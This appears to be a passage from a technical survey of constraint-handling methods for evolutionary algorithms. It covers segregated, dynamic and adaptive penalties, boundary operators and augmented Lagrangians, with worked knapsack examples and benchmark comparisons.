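If a low penalty produces infeasible answers and a high one blocks useful routes, a search might use both at once. Le Riche and colleagues built the segregated genetic algorithm on this idea. They tried it on the kind of problem that Le Riche's thesis dealt with, a composite plate built from as few thin fiber layers, or plies, as possible. Let $N$ be the number of plies and $\lambda$ the critical load factor, the multiple of the required load at which the plate fails. A design is feasible if $\lambda \ge 1$. The score to minimize is

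$$N + 6(1-\lambda) \ \text{ if } \lambda \ge 1, \qquad \frac{N}{\lambda^{p}} \ \text{ if } \lambda < 1.$$

The small bonus in the feasible case favors the stronger of two designs with equally many plies. The exponent $p$ sets the severity of the penalty, and the algorithm uses two values of it, $p_1$ and $p_2$:

1. Score every design twice, once with each penalty, and make two ranked lists.
2. Take the best design from the list with the higher penalty, then the best remaining one from the other list, and continue alternately until $m$ designs are chosen.
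3. Breed $m$ new designs from these, with parents from either list free to pair up.
4. Put parents and offspring together and return to step 1.

One list tends to contain heavy plates that hold, while the other tends to contain light plates that fail. The optimum lies between them, so crossing designs from the two lists should produce designs close to it. The test population had only eight members, four from each list.

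Michalewicz and colleagues report the results, each from 3,000 independent searches. They measure computational effort as the number of designs a search must evaluate before 80% of the runs have found a practical optimum, defined as a feasible plate of minimum weight whose load factor is within 0.1% of the best. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with both penalties equal.

| Penalty exponents | Evaluations needed |
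|---|---|
| 0.4 only | not reached in 6,000 (15% of runs succeeded) |
| 0.5 only | 1,380 |
| 5.0 only | 3,980 |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 1,270 |
| 5.0 and 0.4 | 3,350 |
| 5.0 and 0.5 | 990 |

The published table lists the last pair as 0.5 and 0.5. This is evidently an error, since equal values would reduce the method to the ordinary algorithm.

An exponent of 0.4 failed even though it obeys the minimum penalty rule. Most runs got stuck at an infeasible plate with 44 plies and a load factor of about 0.8, while the optimum has 48 plies and a load factor of about 1.01. With these rounded figures, the optimum scores 47.9 and the infeasible plate scores $44/0.8^{0.4} \approx 48.1$. The optimum is better, as the rule requires, but by so little that the search seldom reached it. Raising the exponent to 0.5 raises the infeasible plate's score to 49.2, which is enough to prevent this failure. At 5.0 the plate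 scores 134, and light plates that fail can no longer serve as stepping stones.

Using two penalties made the search less sensitive to a bad choice, and the best pair needed 28% fewer evaluations than the best single value. However, the worst pair took well over twice as long as a well-chosen single penalty. The experimenters also knew from earlier trials which values were too low and too high. Coello Coello considers the need to find two such values, one on either side of the right one, the method's main weakness on a new problem.

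### Searching along the boundary

When the optimum is known to lie on the boundary of the feasible region, the search can stay on that boundary throughout. Schoenauer and Michalewicz (1996), in *Evolutionary Computation at the Edge of Feasibility*, designed mutation and crossover operators that turn boundary points into other boundary points. They blamed the poor results of many earlier methods on an inability to search the boundary area precisely.

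Their main test was a hard problem due to Keane, which asks for the maximum of

$$\left|\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n \cos^4 x_i - 2\prod_{i=1}^n \cos^2 x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n i\,x_i^2}}\right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \prod_{i=1}^n x_i \ge 0.75.$$

The variables' sum is also limited, but this limit is not active near the best solutions. The search keeps the product of the variables at exactly 0.75. Crossover of parents $x$ and $y$ gives the child the values $x_i^{\alpha} y_i^{1-\alpha}$ for a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If both parents have the product 0.75, so does the child, because $0.75^{\alpha} \cdot 0.75^{1-\alpha} = 0.75$. Mutation multiplies one variable by a random factor and divides another by the same factor.

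With 20 variables and a population of 30, every run reached 0.80 within 4,000 generations, and the final values all lay between 0.8030 and 0.8036. This narrow range suggests that the operators made the search very reliable. Keane's own genetic algorithm, which used a penalty, had reached about 0.76, but it used only 20,000 evaluations, compared with about 120,000 for 4,000 generations of 30.

Schoenauer and Michalewicz also tried a problem with an equality constraint, whose solutions must lie exactly on a sphere. Their operators produced only points on the sphere. With 20 variables, all runs came within 1% of the known optimum in fewer than 6,000 generations.

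These results require the designer to know in advance which constraint is active at the optimum and to have a formula for it simple enough to build operators from. The method therefore cannot be used when that constraint is available only through a simulator. Coello Coello adds that it would explore only one feasible region if there were several separate ones. The method also keeps no infeasible candidates, so it removes the need for stepping stones only where the boundary connects the starting point to the optimum.

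Glover's strategic oscillation, an older method from operations research, lets the search cross the boundary some way into the infeasible region, then tightens the penalty until the search returns, and repeats this from different directions. Michalewicz notes that it often helps to spend extra time close to the boundary, with a series of short crossings before each long one.

### Reserving places for infeasible candidates

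Singh, Ray and colleagues took a more general approach in their infeasibility-driven evolutionary algorithm, which divides the population into feasible and infeasible candidates and reserves a fixed share of places for the infeasible ones. It ranks these by objective and violation together, so those with a good objective and a small violation survive. The search can then approach the boundary of the feasible region from both sides.

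In the knapsack example, ABCD and then ACD could occupy a reserved place while BCD kept its own, so the search could move towards AC without giving up a good feasible set, even temporarily. The designer would have to choose the size of the reserved share instead of $r$, and each place given to an infeasible candidate leaves one fewer for improving the feasible ones. If the feasible region is large and connected, reserving places is probably a waste.

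*Use of Infeasible Solutions During Constrained Evolutionary Search* (2016), a short survey, reports that interest in methods that keep infeasible candidates grew after several studies found shortcomings in always preferring feasible ones.

### What runtime theory adds

Experiments can show that one method beat another on a given problem. In runtime analysis, researchers try to prove how long an algorithm will take and how that time grows with the size of the problem. The time is usually the expected number of steps before the algorithm first reaches an optimum. Researchers usually study small artificial problems because they can calculate the expected times.

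Here is one in which rejection is costly. A candidate is a string of 100 bits and its objective is the number of ones, but strings with exactly 98 or 99 ones are infeasible. The optimum, all ones, is feasible. The algorithm keeps a single string, flips each bit with a probability of 1/100, and accepts the result if its score is no worse. Suppose that it has reached 97 ones. If it rejects infeasible strings, it has to flip the three remaining zeros at once and nothing else, which takes about 2.65 million attempts on average. A fixed charge for infeasible strings changes this drastically:

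- With a charge below 1, the search can gain one bit at a time and needs fewer than 500 attempts.
- With a charge between 1 and 2, it has to gain two bits at once to get past the charge, and needs about 9,000.
- With a charge above 2, it is back to 2.65 million, as with rejection.

For strings of length $n$, the three running times grow roughly in proportion to $n$, $n^2$ and $n^3$. A wider infeasible band would raise the exponent in the third. Yet no infeasible string can beat the optimum here, however small the penalty, so the minimum penalty rule does not rule out any of the three.

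Infeasible candidates can be just as harmful. Suppose a knapsack has a capacity of 50 and there are 100 items, each of value 1 and weight 1. If the same algorithm starts with an overfull load and the penalty is 1.1 per unit of excess weight, it removes the surplus within a few hundred attempts. If the penalty is 0.9, it adds all 100 items instead. It could then reach a load of exactly 50 only by flipping 50 bits at once, which would take about $10^{71}$ attempts.

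Zhou and He (2007), in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, proved that the algorithm benefits greatly from a higher penalty coefficient in some examples and from a lower one in others. For the knapsack problem, the expected time ranges from polynomial to exponential depending on the coefficient. They also showed that, with suitable coefficients, comparing two candidates by penalized fitness is equivalent to preferring the feasible one, or to preferring the one with the better objective. No fixed penalty coefficient, and no fixed policy of rejecting or accepting infeasible candidates, can therefore be right for every problem.

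*Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) revisited an earlier theoretical study of two simple problems, which had argued that infeasible solutions can help or hinder depending on the fitness landscape. From new experiments and mathematics, While and Hingston concluded that the important effect is on the probability of finding the optimum at all, so expected time may not be the best way to describe it.

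The difference matters in practice because a few runs that are stuck almost forever can dominate an average. In the 100-item knapsack, a search with the lower penalty that starts underfull will usually pass through a load of 50 on its way up, within a few hundred attempts. One that starts overfull will practically never reach that load. The average is therefore astronomical, but someone who can run a million evaluations needs to know how many runs will succeed within that limit. While and Hingston also tested a method that treats constraint violation as a separate objective, and it did better than the single-objective approaches on an additional test problem.

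## Penalties that grow on a schedule

A dynamic penalty starts low, so that the population can explore by passing through infeasible candidates. It rises with the generations until breaking a constraint no longer gives a candidate an advantage, which ensures that the search ends with a feasible one. The user must still choose the whole schedule before the run, as with a constant penalty.

### A weight that rises every generation

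In 1994 Joines and Houck proposed a simple formula that later studies often used for comparison. For minimization, the fitness in generation $t$ is

$$f(x) + (Ct)^a \sum_i v_i(x)^b,$$

where $v_i$ is the violation of constraint $i$. They set $C$ to 0.5 and tried 1 and 2 for each of the exponents $a$ and $b$.

With $a = 1$, the weight is half the generation number. In the knapsack example, ABCD has the highest score for the first nine generations and ABC has it from generation 11 to 19. The weight reaches the threshold of 10 at generation 20, and AC alone has the highest score from generation 21. With $a = 2$, the weight rises from 9 at generation 6 to 12.25 at generation 7, so AC has the highest score from generation 7.

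A rising weight can help a search that a fixed one would trap. Take the crude search from the previous section, which improves an empty knapsack by random single changes. Let it make at most one change per generation while the weight grows with $a = 1$:

1. By generation 4 it has added all four items, because every addition still pays.
2. At generation 11 it drops D, which leaves ABC.
3. At generation 21 it drops either B, which gives AC, or C, which gives the overweight set AB.
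4. A search at AB stays there until generation 81, when the weight passes 40 and dropping B improves the score. It then adds C or D to A.

Three quarters of these searches end at AC and the rest at AD. At a fixed weight of 11, only 37.5% reached AC, and another 37.5% ended permanently at AB. But the schedule has to run long enough, because half of the searches return an overweight set if the run stops at generation 50.

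The formula does not depend on the length of the run. Michalewicz's runs in *Genetic Algorithms, Numerical Optimization, and Constraints* lasted 5,000 generations. With $a = 2$, the weight would be 2,500 at generation 100 and 6.25 million at the end. The test covered the five problems on which the death penalty had done badly. The rising weight beat the penalty with levels on almost all of them and did very well on the two with quadratic objectives. But it often grew too fast to be useful, and in most runs the best candidate appeared early.

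One of the five problems has eight variables, six constraints and an optimum of 7,049. The median run returned 4,213 and violated three constraints, each by at least 0.1. With both exponents at 2, the values that Michalewicz quotes, the penalty for those violations would be at least 187,500 by the last generation, while the violations lowered the objective by only about 2,800. The final weight was therefore high enough, but the population had probably converged too far by then to return to the feasible region.

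The useful period can be short. In the knapsack population of ABCD, ABC, ABD and AC, value and excess weight both influence the ranking only while the penalty weight is between 5 and 20. This lasts from generation 11 to 39 with $a = 1$, but only from generation 5 to 8 with $a = 2$.

### The shape of the curve

A schedule can also depend on the fraction of the run that has passed. Kazarlis and Petridis (1998), in *Varying fitness functions in genetic algorithms*, multiplied the whole penalty by a factor that rises towards 1 over the run. As Coello Coello reports, they compared linear, quadratic, cubic, quartic and exponential growth, and a curve with five steps. Their two test problems were cutting stock, which means cutting ordered pieces from standard lengths or sheets with little waste, and unit commitment, which means deciding which power stations to run at what times. The best factor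 overall was

$$\left(\frac{g}{G}\right)^2,$$

where $g$ is the current generation and $G$ the total number.

The exponent determines how much of the run the search spends below the threshold. If the penalty weight in the knapsack example ends at 50, it passes the threshold of 10 after 20% of the run with linear growth, 45% with quadratic growth and 67% with quartic growth. A higher exponent leaves more time for exploring and less for improving feasible candidates.

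The result does not show that quadratic growth is best in general. Crossley and Williams compared six penalty coefficients, one of them constant, on four engineering problems. According to Coello Coello, a coefficient that grew linearly did best overall, and one that grew quadratically did poorly. No coefficient gave the best result in the fewest evaluations on every problem. A growth rate is also of little use without a scale, which the user still has to choose. Kazarlis and Petridis multiplied their violation terms by 1,000, and Coello Coello complains that they gave no reason for this number.

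### Cooling in stages

Some schedules keep the weight constant until the search has settled, and only then raise it. *Evolutionary Optimization of Constrained Problems*, by Michalewicz and Attia, describes Genocop II, a system that works this way. Its stages come from a classical method that repeatedly minimizes the objective plus a squared penalty, raising the weight each time. That method had fallen into disuse because heavy weights cause numerical trouble in the second derivatives. A genetic algorithm uses no derivatives, so it avoids this difficulty.

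The weight is $1/(2T)$, where $T$ is called the temperature, by analogy with simulated annealing, a search method that accepts fewer and fewer bad moves as it "cools". The procedure is as follows:

1. Separate the linear constraints from the others. Special operators, which a later section describes, keep every candidate within the linear ones.
2. Choose a starting point and fill the population with copies of it. Mutation soon makes them differ.
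3. List the nonlinear equations, and any nonlinear inequalities that the starting point violates. Only these constraints incur a penalty.
4. Run the genetic algorithm until it converges, with $T = 1$ in the first stage. The fitness is the objective plus $1/(2T)$ times the sum of the squared violations.
5. Take the best candidate as the next starting point, update the list, divide $T$ by 10 and return to step 4.

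The standard schedule ends at $T = 0.000001$, so the weight rises from 0.5 to 500,000. Most stages in the original tests took about 1,000 generations with a population of 70.

Michalewicz and Attia illustrate the method with a problem in two variables: minimize $x_1 x_2^2$ subject to $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 2$. The optimum is at about (−0.816, −1.155), on the boundary. The starting point (−0.99, −0.99) is feasible, so the first stage has no penalty, and it ends at (−1.5, −1.5), where $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 4.5$. The method then adds the constraint to the list of those it penalizes. The second stage, with $T = 0.1$, ends at (−0.832, −1.180), which exceeds the limit by 0.083. The third stage, with $T = 0.01$, ends at a point that exceeds it by 0.0085.

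The violation falls about tenfold with each stage, as it should when the weight of a squared penalty rises tenfold. Each stage starts from the previous answer, so it has to correct only a small error.

In this example the first stage ended close to the solution, and tenfold cooling suited the problem. Another test problem was to minimize $0.01x_1^2 + x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 x_2 \ge 25$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \ge 25$. Tenfold cooling gave poor results there, but starting at $T = 5$ and halving $T$ at each stage brought the search very close to the optimum in three stages. The solution lies far along a curved boundary from the starting point, and a penalty weight that rises quickly probably keeps the population near the closest part of that boundary.

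In the later test, Genocop II gave the best results of all the methods on three of the five problems. It did poorly on the problem with ten variables, where Michalewicz improved its results considerably by cooling faster, a hundredfold per stage. The standard schedule was therefore too fast for one problem and too slow for another, and the method has no rule for choosing the cooling rate.

Another annealing scheme, described by Coello Coello, shows how much the scale of the violations matters. Joines and Houck also tried adding $e^{(Ct)^a \sum_i v_i^b}$ to the objective, with $C = 0.05$ and $a = b = 1$. They had not put the constraints on a common scale, and the exponential sometimes exceeded the largest number the computer could hold. In double-precision arithmetic, a total violation of 100 would cause this overflow by generation 142.

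Carlson and colleagues instead multiplied the objective by $e^{-M/T}$, where $M$ is the violation. They lowered $T$ from the mean violation at the start to a hundredth of the mean violation in the last generation. For a positive objective that is to be maximized, such as the knapsack's value, this removes a fraction of the score, so changing the objective's units from dollars to cents makes no difference. Because $T$ is tied to the mean violation, changing the constraint's units makes no difference either. The rate of lowering $T$ must still be found by trial and error.

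### When a low start misleads

Runarsson and Yao point out that most dynamic penalties underpenalize at first and overpenalize by the end. They expect this to work when the best solution ignoring constraints is near the best feasible one, and to fail when the two are far apart, because the low early penalty leads the population to the wrong region.

The knapsack is a favorable case, since dropping two items from ABCD gives AC. For an unfavorable one, suppose we maximize an objective over a single variable $x$ that lies between 0 and 10 and has to be at most 7. The objective has peaks of 10 at $x = 2$ and 20 at $x = 9$. It falls by 6 per unit of distance from either peak until the two slopes meet at about $x = 4.7$. The best feasible point is $x = 2$.

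Under a low weight, the population gathers around 9. Once the weight passes 6, the population moves down to the boundary at 7, where the score is 8. To reach the better peak at 2, it would have to cross the valley where the slopes meet, where the objective is only −6. With a fixed weight of 7 from the start, the peak at 2 would have had the highest score in the first generation. The lightly penalized exploration at the beginning causes the failure here, and raising the weight more slowly would only give the population more time to gather at 9.

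Schoenauer and Xanthakis's behavioral memory, described in the previous section, optimizes the objective only after handling the constraints, so the objective cannot draw the population away at the start. On the eight-variable problem where the rising weight failed, its median run was feasible, with a value of 8,271, about 17% above the optimum. But Michalewicz got no meaningful results from it on the ten-variable problem, where only about 0.0003% of the search space is feasible. Satisfying the constraints one after another was apparently too hard there for the method to reach a useful starting point.

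### Scheduled weights against stochastic ranking

Most comparisons of constraint-handling methods also change the search algorithm, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. Runarsson and Yao avoided this by using the same evolution strategy with three treatments of the constraints. The strategy produces 200 offspring per generation and keeps the best 30 as parents. Two of the treatments were Joines and Houck's schedules, with weights of $g/2$ and $(g/2)^2$ in generation $g$. The third was stochastic ranking, which uses no weight. When at least one of two candidates is infeasible, it decides at random whether to compare them by objective or by violation. Runarsson and Yao made 30 runs on each of 13 standard functions, with 1,750 generations per run on all but one function.

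Stochastic ranking had better best, median, mean and worst results than the schedule with weight $g/2$ on ten functions. The two methods tied on g12. On g09, stochastic ranking found the optimum, but the schedule had better median, mean and worst results. On g02, Keane's problem from the previous section, the schedule was better only in its best result. The weight $(g/2)^2$ improved most of the schedule's results, but the schedule still beat stochastic ranking only on g02.

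In *Ecology-inspired Evolutionary Algorithm using Feasibility-based Grouping for Constrained Optimization*, Yuchi and Kim reprint one set of the schedule's results, evidently the one for $(g/2)^2$. The table gives some of these results, with every function stated as a minimization.

| Function | Best known value | Median with weight (g/2)² | Median generation of best result | Stochastic ranking |
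|---|---|---|---|---|
| g01 | −15.000 | −15.000 | 217 | optimum in all 30 runs |
| g03 | −1.000 | −0.045 | 996 | optimum in all 30 runs |
| g04 | −30,665.5 | −30,060.6 | 4 | optimum in all 30 runs |
| g05 | 5,126.5 | nothing feasible | – | mean of 5,128.8 |
| g06 | −6,961.8 | −6,547.4 | 13 | optimum in 20 runs |

Runs with the schedule also found no feasible solution to g10, an eight-variable problem. Michalewicz's runs with a rising weight had ended outside the feasible region on the same problem, so two different search algorithms failed on it in the same way. The objective can fall to 2,100 if the search ignores the constraints, less than a third of the feasible optimum, which makes g10 a good example of the danger that Runarsson and Yao describe.

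With the weight $g/2$, the search found nothing feasible on g03 either, because the weight never grew large enough. The problem is to maximize the product of ten numbers between 0 and 1 whose squares sum to 1, scaled so that the best feasible value is 1. Setting all ten numbers to 1 raises the scaled product to 100,000 and violates the constraint by 9. With a squared penalty, the weight has to exceed about 1,235 before this point scores worse than the feasible optimum, but $g/2$ is only 875 at the end of the run. The weight $(g/2)^2$ passes 1,235 at generation 71.

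The problem on g04 seems different, because the typical run found its best feasible candidate at generation 4 and nothing better in the remaining 1,746 generations. The squared penalty may be part of the cause, since the population follows a minimum that lies slightly outside the feasible region.

Yuchi and Kim kept the same schedule but ranked feasible and infeasible candidates separately and took parents from both groups. If 20 of the 200 offspring are feasible, the best three of those become parents along with 27 infeasible ones. With this change, the typical run on g04 kept improving until generation 545 and came much closer to the optimum. Across the 13 functions, the change improved 27 of the 52 summary results and worsened six. The modified method found feasible solutions on g05 in three of 30 runs, but still found none on g10. Some of the schedule's failures therefore came from losing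 feasible candidates in a joint ranking, which a different curve might not have prevented.

Stochastic ranking had some advantage in the comparison, because Runarsson and Yao tried several values of its one parameter and used one that worked well, but kept Joines and Houck's constant of 0.5 for both schedules. A larger constant would have fixed the failure of $g/2$ on g03. But finding the right constant for each function would have taken extra runs, while stochastic ranking did well on most of the 13 functions with a single setting.

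## Penalties adjusted by feedback from the population

An adaptive penalty uses feedback from the population to adjust the penalty weight during the run. The algorithm raises the weight if the best candidates keep violating constraints, and can lower it again once they stop. A schedule raises the weight at the same pace whether or not candidates are violating constraints.

### Raising and lowering a single weight

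Bean and Hadj-Alouane developed one of the best-known rules. Their fitness, as Coello Coello gives it, adds $\lambda(t)$ times the total violation to the objective, with inequality violations squared. After each generation $t$ the weight changes as follows:

$$\lambda(t+1) = \begin{cases} \lambda(t)/\beta_1 & \text{if the best candidate was feasible in all of the last } k \text{ generations,}\\ \beta_2\,\lambda(t) & \text{if it was feasible in none of them,}\\ \lambda(t) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

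Both constants are greater than 1. The table shows the rule applied to the knapsack with $\beta_1 = 3$, $\beta_2 = 2$, $k = 1$, a starting weight of 4 and the linear penalty. It assumes that the population always contains the set with the highest score.

| Generation | Weight | Best set | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | ABCD | 116 | double |
| 2 | 8 | ABC | 98 | double |
| 3 | 16 | AC | 90 | divide by 3 |
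| 4 | 5.3 | ABC | 108.7 | double |
| 5 | 10.7 | AC | 90 | divide by 3 |
| 6 | 3.6 | ABCD | 118.7 | double |

The penalty weight keeps crossing the threshold of 10 without settling there, and it stays between 3.3 and 20. In the long run, AC leads in about 39% of the generations and an overweight set leads in the rest. The leading set in the last generation may therefore be overweight, so the program has to record the best feasible set it finds.

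With both constants at 2, the weight would alternate between 8 and 16 forever. Bean and Hadj-Alouane require the constants to differ to avoid such cycles, but this is not always enough. With $\beta_1 = 4$ and $\beta_2 = 2$, the weight repeats 4, 8, 16.

Feedback helps a stuck search. The crude single-change search got stuck at the overweight set AB under a fixed penalty weight of 11. With feedback, the penalty weight doubles for as long as the search stays there, from 11 to 22 to 44, and at 44, dropping B improves the score.

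Feedback doesn't help if a low starting weight has led the population to the wrong region. In the earlier example with peaks at 2 and 9, the rising weight eventually pushes the population from 9 down to the feasible boundary. The best candidate is then feasible, so the weight falls and the population climbs back towards 9 without reaching the best feasible point at 2.

Hadj-Alouane and Bean's *A Genetic Algorithm for the Multiple-Choice Integer Program* (1997) applies a penalty of this kind to problems in which the user must pick exactly one option from each of several groups, subject to further constraints. It proves that the algorithm finds an optimal solution with probability one, although this result gives no limit on how long the search takes. It also proves that the penalty has weak duality, meaning that the best penalized score is never worse than the best feasible value, whatever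 the weight, and strong duality, meaning that a suitable weight makes the two equal. Both properties hold in the knapsack example, where the best penalized score never falls below 90 and equals 90 once the weight reaches the threshold.

In tests, the algorithm found suboptimal solutions in less time than the standard optimization package OSL took. This is useful to people who can accept a suboptimal solution, but the times are not directly comparable if OSL ran until it had proved its answer optimal.

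Rasheed used a more cautious rule for engineering problems such as the design of a supersonic transport aircraft. The penalty weight rises when the fittest candidate is infeasible, but falls only when the whole population is feasible. If AC is the fittest candidate but the population still contains some overweight sets, the penalty weight does not change. This should reduce the constant swinging, and it keeps some candidates on the infeasible side of the boundary, where Rasheed wanted to search.

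### Scaling the penalty by the gap in the objective

Smith and Tate, and later Coit, used the objective values found so far to set the size of the penalty. For minimization, the fitness is

$$f(x) + (B_{\text{feas}} - B_{\text{all}}) \sum_i \left(\frac{v_i(x)}{\text{NFT}}\right)^{\kappa}.$$

$B_{\text{feas}}$ is the best objective value of any feasible candidate so far, and $B_{\text{all}}$ is the best of any candidate, feasible or not. NFT is the near-feasibility threshold, the distance from the feasible region that the user considers reasonably close. Coit and Smith suggested setting the exponent $\kappa$ to 2.

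A candidate that violates one constraint by exactly the threshold receives a penalty equal to the gap between the best objective value overall and the best feasible one. Even if the candidate has that best overall value, it can only tie with the best feasible candidate. Candidates closer to feasibility receive smaller penalties and can rank first.

Suppose a knapsack search has found ABCD (140) and BCD (80), so the gap is 60, and let the threshold be 2. AB and ACD exceed the limit by 1, so each receives a penalty of $60 \times (1/2)^2 = 15$ and scores 85, ahead of BCD. ABC scores −110. Selection therefore favors the two sets just over the limit, and removing D from ACD gives AC. Once the search has found AC, the gap shrinks to 50, AB and ACD score 87.5, and AC leads with 90.

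Stating the values in cents would not change this ranking, because the gap would grow by the same factor as the values. That removes one of the main obstacles to reusing a penalty on another problem. The threshold still matters, because AB and ACD stay ahead of AC if it is above about 2.24.

Coit and Smith therefore proposed shrinking the threshold over time, as $\text{NFT}_0/(1 + ct)$ in generation $t$, where the user picks the starting value and the constant $c$. The threshold should approach zero neither too quickly nor too slowly, so setting its schedule poses the same problem as choosing a cooling rate. The gap can also cause failures, which a later section discusses. For example, it is zero whenever the best candidate overall is feasible, so no candidate receives a penalty.

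In *Adaptive Penalty Methods for Genetic Optimization of Constrained Combinatorial Problems*, Coit, Smith and Tate tested the method on laying out departments of unequal size in a building and on choosing backup components to make a system as reliable as possible within limits on cost and weight. They reported that the penalty was robust to the random seed, the parameter settings, the number and severity of the constraints, and the problem instance. Tate and Smith (1995) had already used an adaptive penalty on the layout problem in *Unequal-area facility layout by genetic search*, where a constraint limits how long and narrow a department may be. They found good feasible layouts even in very tightly constrained cases. Coello Coello notes that the method had apparently been used only on combinatorial problems, so these results are weak evidence that it would work on problems with continuous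 variables.

Gen and Cheng replaced the threshold with the largest violation in the current population, $v_{\max}$. With one constraint, a candidate with violation $v$ keeps a fraction $1 - (v/v_{\max})^{\kappa}$ of its objective value. If the knapsack population contains all the sets, $v_{\max}$ is 6. With $\kappa = 1$, AB and ACD each score 83.3, and AC has the highest score. Raising $\kappa$ to 2 lifts them to 97.2, above AC. Gen and Cheng argued that their method was independent of the problem, but Coello Coello found only one combinatorial application, which is too little evidence for that claim.

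### Separate weights for separate constraints

A single weight can't distinguish a constraint that every candidate meets from one that hardly any do. Eiben and van der Hauw, with colleagues, gave each constraint its own weight on a problem called graph 3-coloring. The task is to give every node of a network one of three colors so that no two connected nodes share a color. Their algorithm leaves a node uncolored if any color would cause a conflict, and the score to minimize is

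$$\sum_i w_i\, u_i(x),$$

where $u_i(x)$ is 1 if node $i$ is uncolored and 0 otherwise. During the run, the weights rise on the nodes that prove hard to color.

Suppose that one candidate leaves only node 7 uncolored and another leaves only node 12. With equal weights, they tie. If node 7 has been uncolored for much of the run and its weight has risen to 5, the second candidate has the lower penalty, 1 compared with 5. This difference can lead a search stuck at candidates that all fail on node 7 to accept a new failure elsewhere. Coello Coello reports that the method outperformed both DSatur, a strong traditional coloring algorithm, and a genetic algorithm designed for grouping problems.

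The same idea works with continuous variables. *Memetic Viability Evolution for Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes a version for CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws candidates from a normal distribution and adapts its shape. The weight of each constraint depends on the number of iterations in which the search has violated it.

Barbosa and Lemonge's method, first published in 2002, also automatically sets the size of each constraint's penalty. *An Adaptive Penalty Method for Genetic Algorithms in Constrained Optimization Problems* describes it as having no parameters for the user to set. The method handles equalities and inequalities, and it can work with a simulator because it does not require an explicit formula relating the constraints to the design variables.

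Other methods adjust the penalty using a summary of the population or of the constraints. Tessema and Yen (2009), in *An Adaptive Penalty Formulation for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, adjust the penalty according to the number of feasible candidates and try to exploit infeasible candidates that have both a good objective and a small violation. They tested this on 22 benchmark functions and claim that it needs no parameter tuning. Farmani and Wright (2003), in *Self-Adaptive Fitness Formulation for Constrained Optimization*, combine all the violations into one measure of infeasibility and apply the penalty in two stages. They tested this on 11 cases.

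### Evolving the weights themselves

If finding good weights is an optimization problem, an evolutionary algorithm can try to solve that too. Coello Coello's own method splits the penalty into $w_1$ times the total violation plus $w_2$ times the number of violated constraints. One population holds candidate solutions, and a second holds pairs of weights:

1. Take a pair of weights from the second population and evolve the solutions under it for a fixed number of generations.
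2. Score the pair by the average fitness of the feasible solutions, plus the number of feasible solutions.
3. Repeat this for every pair, carrying on with the same population of solutions.
4. Produce a new generation of weight pairs by selection, crossover and mutation, and start again.

Step 2 leaves out infeasible solutions because a pair of very low weights would give them excellent fitness, and evolution would then favor weights that hardly penalize anything.

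Adding the number of feasible solutions to their average value rewards weights that produce many of them, but the ranking again depends on the units of the objective. With values in dollars, a knapsack population with 50 feasible sets averaging 70 scores 120, and one with 20 feasible sets averaging 90 scores 110. With values in cents, the scores would be 7,050 and 9,020, and the second population would rank higher. Coello Coello recognizes that the average may need a scaling factor.

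The number of evaluations required is a more serious difficulty. With 50 solutions, 20 pairs of weights and 20 generations per pair, a single generation of weights takes 20,000 evaluations. That is enough to run an ordinary search with each of 20 fixed weights for 20 generations.

### Lagrange multipliers

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on a constraint that an algorithm adjusts until the constraint is met. Optimizers used multipliers long before evolutionary algorithms existed. For the standard problem, the Lagrangian is

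$$L(x) = f(x) + \sum_j \lambda_j h_j(x) + \sum_i \mu_i g_i(x), \qquad \mu_i \ge 0.$$

An exterior penalty is zero wherever the constraint holds. In the Lagrangian, $g_i(x)$ also counts when it is negative, so slack improves a candidate's score. The right multiplier is the rate at which the best objective value would improve if the constraint were slightly looser. When minimizing $x$ subject to $x \ge 1$, the multiplier is 1. It is zero for a constraint that is not active at the optimum, because loosening it would not improve the best value.

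The augmented Lagrangian, which Hestenes and Powell proposed independently in 1969, adds a squared penalty:

$$L_A(x) = L(x) + \frac{\rho}{2}\left[\sum_j h_j(x)^2 + \sum_i \max(0, g_i(x))^2\right].$$

After minimizing this function over $x$, the algorithm adds $\rho$ times each constraint's value to its multiplier, so $\lambda_j$ becomes $\lambda_j + \rho h_j(x)$. For an inequality, $\mu_i$ becomes $\max(0, \mu_i + \rho g_i(x))$, which keeps the multiplier from going negative. The algorithm then minimizes again with the new multipliers.

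The advantage shows in the one-variable example, where a squared penalty with a weight of 10 left the minimum at 0.95 instead of 1. The constraint is active at the answer, so write it as $1 - x = 0$, and set $\rho = 20$, which gives the same penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ the minimum is again at 0.95. The update raises $\lambda$ to $20 \times 0.05 = 1$, and the function to minimize becomes

$$x + (1 - x) + 10(1-x)^2 = 1 + 10(1-x)^2,$$

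whose minimum is at exactly 1, with no increase in the penalty weight.

One update is enough here because the objective is linear. If the objective is $x^2$, each update divides the violation by 11, from 0.09 to 0.008 to 0.0008. The fourth minimization brings it below 0.0001 with the penalty weight still at 10, whereas a penalty alone would need a weight of about 10,000 to reach that level.

The theory assumes differentiable functions. The knapsack problem doesn't meet this assumption, and its multiplier never settles. When the multiplier on the excess weight is between 8 and 10, AC is the best set in the plain Lagrangian, which rewards its one unit of unused capacity. Because of that unused unit, the update lowers the multiplier. Below 8, ABC becomes the best set, but it exceeds the limit by 4, so the update raises the multiplier again.

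### Augmented Lagrangians in evolution strategies

Evolution strategies mostly work with continuous variables, so multipliers suit them better. In 2015 Arnold and Porter proposed an augmented Lagrangian for the (1+1)-ES, the simplest evolution strategy, with one parent and one offspring. *Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling for CMA-ES* (Atamna, Auger and Hansen, 2016) combines an augmented Lagrangian with CMA-ES for problems with a single linear inequality. The algorithm adapts the multiplier and the penalty weight during the run.

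Atamna and colleagues observed linear convergence on convex quadratic and badly scaled test functions. The distance to the optimum shrank by roughly the same factor at every step, so each extra digit of accuracy took about the same number of steps. Evolution strategies can converge this way on simple unconstrained problems, but they often lose this property on constrained problems without a suitable way of handling the constraints, as in the earlier example of mutations shrinking near a boundary.

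The same three researchers also studied this mathematically. *Analysis of Linear Convergence of a (1+1)-ES with Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling* covers one linear inequality, and *Linearly Convergent Evolution Strategies via Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling* covers several active linear constraints. Both build a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, from the algorithm's state variables. If the chain is stable, the algorithm converges linearly.

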